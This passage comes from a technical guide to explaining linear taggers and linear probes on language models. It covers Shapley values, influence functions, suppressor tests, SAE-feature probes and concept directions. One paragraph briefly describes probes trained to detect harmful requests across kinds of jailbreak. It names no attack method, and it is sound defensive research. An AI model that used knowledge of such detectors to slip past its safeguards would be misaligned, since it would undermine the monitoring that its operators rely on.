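Unlike a contribution, a Shapley value also includes the absence of an attribute as evidence. In ELI5's first tagger, for example, title case favours B-LOC over O by 8.70. If one token in ten were in title case, the attribute's Shapley value for this contrast would be +7.83 at a title-case token and −0.87 at any other.

The shortcut works for scores but not for marginals, because marginals are not linear. A token with 20 attributes has about a million possible sets S, even before counting its neighbours' attributes, so programs use approximations. The best known is SHAP.

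When features are correlated, the analyst has to choose between the two versions that Chen and colleagues compared. The version based on weights divides the credit among identical attributes the way training divided the weight. The version that keeps correlations gives identical attributes equal credit, but it requires estimating how the attributes vary together, which is difficult with tens of thousands of them.

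### Influence functions

Influence functions trace a prediction to training data instead of features. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) adapts them to taggers so that a developer can estimate which labelled tokens in the training text most affected the prediction of one entity in a new text.

The exact influence of a training entity is the change in loss at the test entity after retraining with the training entity's labels hidden. Retraining sums over all the labels that the hidden tokens could have. The loss is the negative log probability of the test entity's correct labels, given the labels around them, so this method fixes the neighbouring labels, as in the last row of the two-token example.

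Since retraining for every training entity would take too long, Jain and colleagues estimate the change from slopes:

influence ≈ −g(test) · H⁻¹ · g(train)

Each g is the gradient of one loss with respect to the weights. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how the weights adjust together. The influence is negative when the training labels support the correct test labels and positive when they oppose them.

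For a linear tagger with 0-or-1 attributes, the formula has a simple interpretation. Jain and colleagues show that the slopes for the state weights at a token are its attributes multiplied by its errors. The errors are 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, minus the predicted probabilities. If we leave out H and the transitions, the influence becomes

−(number of shared attributes) × Σ over labels of (error at test token × error at training token)

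A training token therefore has a strong influence if it shares many attributes with the test token and the tagger is still unsure about both. This simplified version counts identical attributes several times, so it can overrate training tokens that share them.

Memory is a serious obstacle. For ELI5's 48,998 state weights, H would have about 2.4 billion entries and take 19 gigabytes. Jain and colleagues use a neural tagger with a CRF layer, and in most of their experiments they leave out H and consider only that layer's weights. Even so, they estimate that storing the slopes for the CoNLL-2003 training text takes 9 gigabytes for single tokens and 240 gigabytes for all possible stretches of text. Storing the features and errors separately reduces the single-token figure by a factor of nine.

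To check the full approximation, they trained a linear tagger on 1,000 CoNLL-2003 examples. They chose 20 wrongly labelled validation tokens and found the 20 most influential training tokens for each. Then they removed these training tokens one by one and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.89.

Influence functions also exposed an inconsistency in a medical dataset. Crowdworkers had labelled the treatments in reports of clinical trials, sometimes including the dose and sometimes not. Medical experts labelled the test reports and left doses out. For each dose that the tagger wrongly included, Jain and colleagues checked whether the strongest supporting and opposing training examples treated doses differently. The examples differed in 97.9% of cases when the method measured the influence of single tokens, but in only 35.4% when it measured the influence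 of whole examples. A simple search for similar tokens reached 87.5%, but it had to be set up to look for conflicting labels, so the developer would already have to suspect the problem.

The advantage of influence functions is limited to systematic errors. When Jain and colleagues replaced labels at random, influence functions were slightly worse than simpler scores, such as the training loss, at finding the affected documents. A developer who wants to know why *cc2305001730* has a large weight can just search the training text for it. Influence functions are more useful when the cause of an error contains no obvious word to search for.

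### Tests with known suppressors

Since nobody knows the correct explanation of a real tagger, researchers test explanation methods on artificial data. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many methods on a linear classifier with one informative feature and one suppressor. These are the values for one of their example settings, in which the noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5:

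| Measure | Informative feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Rise in squared error after setting the weight to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 1.91 | 0.51 |

The suppressor has the larger absolute weight, but setting it to zero raises the error only a quarter as much as setting the other feature to zero. Ablation and permutation therefore rank the two features correctly here, though they still give the suppressor some importance. Permutation always gives the suppressor exactly twice as much importance as ablation does, because shuffling its values adds new noise as well as removing the correction.

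Wilming and colleagues found that LIME and both versions of Shapley values for single predictions also assign importance to the suppressor. In the version that keeps correlations, the suppressor's importance depends on the value of the other feature. Activation patterns and FIRM give the suppressor exactly zero importance. A Shapley value that multiplies each weight by the feature's correlation with the label also gives it zero, unless researchers train a separate model for each set of features.

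Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. Their 8 × 8 pixel images had the same layout as Haufe and colleagues' simulated recordings, with the signal in the two left corners and the disturbance in the two upper corners. They created 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regressions, which were almost perfectly accurate at the highest strength.

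They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen signal pixel above a randomly chosen one without signal. Guessing scores 0.5. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifier was nearly perfect. SHAP did moderately well, and patterns and FIRM approached 1. In one dataset, permutation importance gave the lower left corner, which had only signal, much less importance than the upper right, which had only the disturbance.

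These scores test whether a method accurately reflects the data. A test of which pixels the classifier relied on would have penalised patterns instead, because the classifier did use the upper right corner.

### Correcting local explanations

Gjølbye and colleagues try to extend patterns to single predictions of nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, takes the weights from LIME or a similar method, applies them to real training examples near the input, and calculates how each feature varies with the result.

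In one example, a tagger has three features, s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, and the label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. LIME, SHAP and the model's slopes all give substantial importance to d, which is a suppressor, but PatternLocal gives it almost none.

PatternLocal did much better than the other explanation methods at locating shapes in artificial images. But when the shapes moved around and the noise was correlated, two simple edge detectors did as well or better, even though they don't use the model. These image results are less uniform than the paper suggests when it concludes that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods".

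On brain scans with artificial lesions, the ranking of explanation methods depended on how much of each explanation was scored. The scores below measure the distance between the explanation and the true lesions, so lower is better. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slopes between a blank image and the real one.

| Method | All regions | Only regions with importance above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
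| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |

Even among the regions above 0.9, 83% of PatternLocal's importance was outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients.

PatternLocal would be harder to use on text. It needs similar training examples in which each feature has the same meaning, and positions in two sentences rarely correspond as they do in two brain scans. It is also less necessary for a linear tagger, because a developer can compute ordinary patterns from the tagger's marginals.

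Text has also received less attention in tests that compare explanation methods on data with known answers. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a platform for such tests in *EXACT*, but all its datasets were images, and text datasets were still only planned. They also report that popular methods often have difficulty beating random explanations.

### Do the methods agree on text?

In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) compared explanations of text classifiers on restaurant reviews, sentences from a standard sentiment dataset, and genuine and fake hotel reviews. Their models included linear support vector machines, decision trees and two neural networks. For each text, they measured how much the most important words overlapped when ranked by the model's own weights (or their equivalent), by LIME and by SHAP.

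The methods often disagreed, even about the single most important word. LIME and SHAP were not consistently closer to each other than to the built-in weights, and the overlap was usually smaller for longer texts. These are the ten most important words in one restaurant review according to two explanations of the same linear model:

| Built-in weights | LIME |
|---|---|
| sauce, seating, park, prepared, even, always, can, fresh, quick, favorite | the, dinner, be, quick, and, even, you, always, fresh, favorite |

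Only five words are in both lists, although LIME should roughly reproduce the weights of a linear model. This model returned only a class, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME a probability of 0.999 or 0.001 for each variant. These probabilities didn't reflect small changes in the score, which probably explains part of the difference. With a CRF, LIME could use the exact marginals.

LIME also made different models look more alike than their built-in weights did. Lai and colleagues suggest this is because LIME depends only on what a model predicts. Someone using LIME to compare a linear tagger with a neural one might therefore underestimate how differently they work.

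### Are people helped by seeing weights?

An accurate list of weights is useful only if people can reason with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights.

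Participants who saw a model with two weights were the best at guessing its predictions, while those who saw eight weights did worse than those who saw none. Seeing two weights did not make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have improved their estimates.

Seeing a model's weights made people worse at correcting a serious mistake in its apartment prices. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's price than those who did not. A second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result.

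The likely reason is that the numbers distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. In another experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed this out. People who saw the weights also corrected the model better when they had made their own estimate first. A developer could do the same with a tagger by labelling a sentence before looking at the weights. But the participants were members of the public, and developers who know how a tagger works might respond differently.

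*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) tested how well people can reason from the weights of a logistic model and of a version with linear output. People predicted the direction of a change in the output about equally well for both, but predicted its size much less accurately for the logistic model. A CRF should be at least as hard to reason about, since the same weight can raise a label's marginal probability at one token and lower it at another.

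In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants predicted demand for bicycles. Those who saw how the model worked made smaller errors on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

None of these experiments used a tagger, but a future one could adapt a measure from *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026). In that paper, participants try to identify where a model trained on incomplete data performs poorly. The correct answers are the ranges where that model differs most from one trained on all the data. For a tagger, researchers could leave one kind of name out of the training text and ask developers to identify what is missing by reading the weights.

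### The methods side by side

| Method | Question it answers | Data it needs | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | What does the tagger add up? | None | Overlapping features share weight, and suppressors can have large weights |
| Ablation without retraining | How much does this tagger rely on a feature? | A test text | Identical features make each other look unimportant |
| Ablation with retraining | Can other features replace it? | Training and test texts | It is slow, and an informative feature with a substitute looks useless |
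| Permutation importance | How much accuracy depends on an attribute being at the right tokens? | A labelled text | It tests the tagger on impossible tokens |
| LIME | Which words in this sentence affect this output? | The sentence | It ignores correlations, so suppressors can rank highly |
| Shapley values | How much of this output is due to each feature? | A text for the averages | The answer depends on how the method treats correlations |
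| Activation patterns | Which attributes go together with a predicted label? | A text | They miss features that the tagger uses only to cancel noise |
| Influence functions | Which training labels affected this prediction? | The labelled training text | They need a lot of memory, and the usual shortcuts are approximate |

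## Do the same cautions apply to linear probes on language models?

Most of them do, because a linear probe that labels tokens is a linear tagger with a different kind of attribute. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token, called its activations or hidden state. (Tokens here can be parts of words.) A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes these numbers as its attributes. For a yes-or-no label it computes

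p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

where the h's are the coordinates of the token's hidden state, the w's are their weights, b is a bias, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns the score into a probability.

This form removes two of a CRF's complications. Each coordinate has only one weight, which is already a contrast between "yes" and "no", so there is no constant to add. Probes usually have no transition weights either, so one token's label does not affect the next. They can still use context, because a token's hidden state depends on the text before it.

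### Two probes that label tokens

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find names, dates and citations that a language model has made up. To get labels, they asked models for long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities in each answer and searched the web for evidence. Entities without enough evidence counted as hallucinated. In a test with planted errors, this procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities, so the labels are fairly noisy.

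The probe uses a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Its training accounts for errors that can be in only part of an entity, such as the last digits of "born in 2002". Training first compares every token's probability with its entity's label, then gradually shifts to comparing only the highest probability in each entity. One high-scoring token is then enough to flag a hallucinated entity, but every token of a genuine one has to score low. This rule treats an entity as a unit, which is part of what transition weights do in a CRF.

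The table compares the linear probe with the best of three measures of the model's own uncertainty. The scores are AUROCs for distinguishing hallucinated entities from genuine ones or, for the maths problems, wrong answers from right ones.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: uncertainty | Llama 3.1 8B: probe | Llama 3.3 70B: uncertainty | Llama 3.3 70B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
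| Long medical answers | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.647 | 0.873 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.842 | 0.948 |
| Maths problems | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

The probe was clearly better than the uncertainty measures on long answers, but on the other two tests one of those measures was slightly better for the smaller model. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine entities, the larger model's probe found 65% of the hallucinated ones in long factual answers. Obeso and colleagues consider their detectors too unreliable for practical use.

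*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a tagger that the interpretability company Goodfire built with Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. It finds four types of personal data in messages to Rakuten's AI agents: names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. For privacy reasons, the developers trained it only on synthetic messages. Llama 3.1 8B processes each message, and a second network, a sparse autoencoder, converts the 4,096 numbers in each hidden state into 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at any token. A classifier then labels each token with one of the four types or "none".

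The tagger reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when the developers prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data. It also found more of the personal data in real messages than taggers trained on the raw activations. A smaller language model that the developers fine-tuned for the task found exact matches just as well and partial matches better. Rakuten deployed the sparse-autoencoder version.

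The two main classifiers that Goodfire compared are a random forest for sparse features and XGBoost for raw activations. Both combine many decision trees, so neither is linear or has a list of weights like a CRF's. Goodfire calls the features that the tagger uses "very interpretable" but leaves those results for later work.

### Why single coordinates are hard to read

A dense probe has a weight for every raw coordinate, and a name like "coordinate 2,113" is as uninformative as "ft_wo_91" in the French tweet tagger. Looking up the tokens for which a coordinate is high may not help either, because the choice of coordinates is largely arbitrary.

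Suppose a probe has weights of 3 and 4 on two coordinates. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points in the direction (3, 4), the same probe has weights of 5 and 0. Every token gets the same score, and the L2 penalty is unchanged because 3² + 4² = 5² + 0². The second coordinate had the larger weight but now has a weight of zero, so we can't use the L2 penalty to decide which set of weights is right.

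A CRF's attributes are the obvious axes for reading its weights, since rotating them would produce mixtures that are hard to interpret, such as "0.6 × is capitalised + 0.8 × previous word is calle". A language model's hidden states have no such obvious axes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) consider it unlikely that any coordinates of the hidden states are special.

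The axes for neurons, the individual units inside a layer, are not arbitrary, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. But the two detectors above use hidden states instead.

### Lists of named features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one way to get readable attributes. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from that list. It is trained to rebuild the hidden state accurately while keeping few features active. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts in which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what the texts have in common. A probe trained on SAE features can therefore give one of its largest weights to a feature named "mentions of living rooms".

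Like activation patterns, the best-known lists of this kind show which features go with the label. They are not ranked by weight. Kantamneni and colleagues ranked features by the difference between their average values in the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on those. To find the single best feature for a task, they tested features one at a time. A pure suppressor has the same average in both classes, so it would rank last and be left out of the probe. Leaving it out makes the lists safer to read but may also make the probe less accurate.

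The lists exposed several faults in datasets. In a task to distinguish ChatGPT text from human text, a single feature reached an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The probe used only the last token of each text, which was more often a full stop in the ChatGPT texts and more often a space in the human ones.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind report a similar problem in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. When they were training probes to recognise harmful requests, one of the best features responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, because all the harmful ones were instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes.

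Kantamneni and colleagues used another feature to find wrong labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The feature was active on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it didn't match the label looked ungrammatical to them too. They then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the label in 25% of cases. Some of those differences may be the language models' mistakes, since a similar check with human judges had found 13%.

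None of this strictly required an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it also scored punctuation highest. The same kind of probe also picked out mislabelled CoLA sentences. So we can interpret a dense probe by looking at the tokens it scores highest, even if its weights are unreadable.

The names of SAE features can also be wrong or incomplete. One feature separated Italian from non-Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The living-room feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations because it was not active on the French phrase, which a reader of the list would have had no reason to expect.

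### Are readable probes as accurate?

In most comparisons, SAE probes were less accurate than dense ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tested both on 113 tasks. Their probes classify whole texts from the last token, so they are not taggers, but the attributes are the same. For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score. When SAE probes were among the options, they were chosen for 14 tasks, but the average test score was slightly lower than without them. SAE probes also didn't improve results on average when training data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were noisy.

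The DeepMind team expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe with few features should be less able to rely on accidental cues. They trained probes on harmful requests with some kinds of jailbreak (text meant to get past a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. Dense probes were nearly perfect on familiar and new data. SAE probes with at least five features were nearly perfect on the familiar data but worse on the new. The comparison somewhat favours the dense probes, because the team had used SAE features to clean the data for both.

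Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, got the opposite result. They summed each SAE feature over a text's tokens, replaced the sum with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on all the features. The regression detected toxic text in several languages with an F1 between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on hidden states.

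However, the hidden-state probe used only the last token, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this choice can affect the comparison. In their data, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when both kinds of probe used the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use the whole text. The figure fell to 8.7% when dense probes could also use the whole text. Gallifant and colleagues also note that different selection methods led to different important features, so a list of top features depends partly on the method used.

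Goodfire's result is harder to explain this way, since both of its classifiers label single tokens. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons, including the large difference between synthetic and real messages, the Japanese text and the relatively small number of SAE features.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues in a comment on the DeepMind post that such contests do not test whether SAEs find understandable concepts. Even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. He would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a probe may use.

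Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar. They had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On two tasks with altered test data, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the altered data, so irrelevant features were not the main cause of that loss.

### Weights and class averages in 150 probes

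The strongest evidence about the weights of dense probes comes from Mehrafarin and Konstas's *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). They had two language models reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks. They then copied the hidden state of each reasoning token into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was right and "failed" otherwise. They trained linear probes to predict this label from the state, with average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80.

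The researchers studied 150 probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, two models and three layers per model. For each probe, they computed the weight vector, the activation pattern and the difference between the average recovering state and the average failed state. They compared these by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Comparison (median cosine) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
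|---|---|---|
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Pattern and class-mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights, least similar pair of training runs | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, least similar pair of training runs | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A cosine of 0.30 is an angle of about 73 degrees, so the weights are a poor guide to how the two kinds of state differ. They are also less stable. The last two rows compare five versions of each probe, each trained with a different fifth of the questions left out. Any two versions share three quarters of their training questions, but the angle between the weights of the least similar pair is typically more than 30 degrees.

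Mehrafarin and Konstas attribute the gap between weights and patterns to noise cancelling, which also produces suppressors. Differences in scale could also cause much of it. For example, two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 10 that matter equally on a common scale have weights of 1 and 0.1 on the original scale. Multiplying each weight by its coordinate's variance gives a pattern of 1 and 10. The cosine between weights and pattern is only 0.20, although neither coordinate cancels any noise. The researchers trained on rescaled coordinates but compared the vectors on the original scale. Repeating the comparison on the rescaled coordinates would help separate the two explanations.

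The cosine of 0.99 is not very surprising, because the pattern and the class-mean difference point in exactly the same direction in a probe fitted by least squares with no penalty. A logistic regression usually comes close. For these probes, subtracting one class average from the other gives practically the same information as the pattern, without training a probe.

### Which direction is the concept?

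A probe's weights and the class-mean difference are both called "the direction" of a concept, but they suit different purposes. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, needed a direction for changing what an image classifier relies on. They used Waterbirds, a benchmark for telling landbirds from waterbirds. Their training images showed every landbird on land and every waterbird on water, so the classifier could label them correctly from the background alone.

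To fix this, they penalized any change in the classifier's output along the direction that represents the background. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the different versions of the penalty. They computed the direction by showing 64 birds on both backgrounds and subtracting the average activations. This class-mean difference worked better than the probe directions they tested.

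The heartbeat example, with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, shows how a probe's direction can fail when the aim is an output that ignores s. The best weights for s are (1, −1), but a change in s moves the measurements only along (1, 0). A penalty along (1, −1) still allows the output x₁ + x₂ = s + 2d, which depends on s, while a penalty along (1, 0) allows only multiples of x₂, which don't depend on s.

The class-mean difference can also mislead, because it includes everything else that differs between the classes. Fel and colleagues avoided this by showing the same birds on both backgrounds. If they had compared landbirds on land with waterbirds on water, the direction would have mixed bird and background. The probe's weights may still be the better choice for detecting a concept, because they cancel noise.

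### Which cautions carry over?

| Caution from taggers | Dense probe | Probe on SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant to an attribute's weights changes nothing | Applies only if each label has its own weight | The same |
| Some pairs have no weight because they never occur in training | Does not apply, because every coordinate has a value at every token | Applies to features that are never active in training |
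| Overlapping attributes share weight | Applies, and rotation makes single weights even less meaningful | Applies, for example when an SAE splits one concept into several features |
| A strong cue weakens the others | Applies | Applies |
| A large weight may only cancel noise | Applies | Applies, unless selection by class averages removes such features |
| Rare attributes can have large weights but little effect | Rarely applies, but differences in scale matter more | Applies |
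| A feature can change the next token's label through transitions | Does not apply without transition weights | The same |

Probes also need two cautions that taggers do not. A CRF's weights produce the labels that people want to explain, whereas a probe's weights are separate from the language model that people usually want to learn about. The model also may not use the information that the probe finds. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a direction for each task from the averages of that task's recovering and failed states. When they turned the model's hidden state towards this direction, accuracy stayed at 46% in one model and fell from 52% to 50% in the other. Directions built separately for each question, with knowledge of which states had led to the right answer, raised accuracy to 85% and 86%.

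The second caution is that a probe's attributes are a neural network's activations, and further training can change what they represent, whereas a CRF attribute such as "is capitalised" means the same thing however often a developer retrains the CRF. When Fel and colleagues kept their penalty on the original background direction, the classifier came to represent the background along a different one, so they had to recompute the direction every 100 training steps. An old probe, or an old list of what its features mean, may therefore not fit an updated model.
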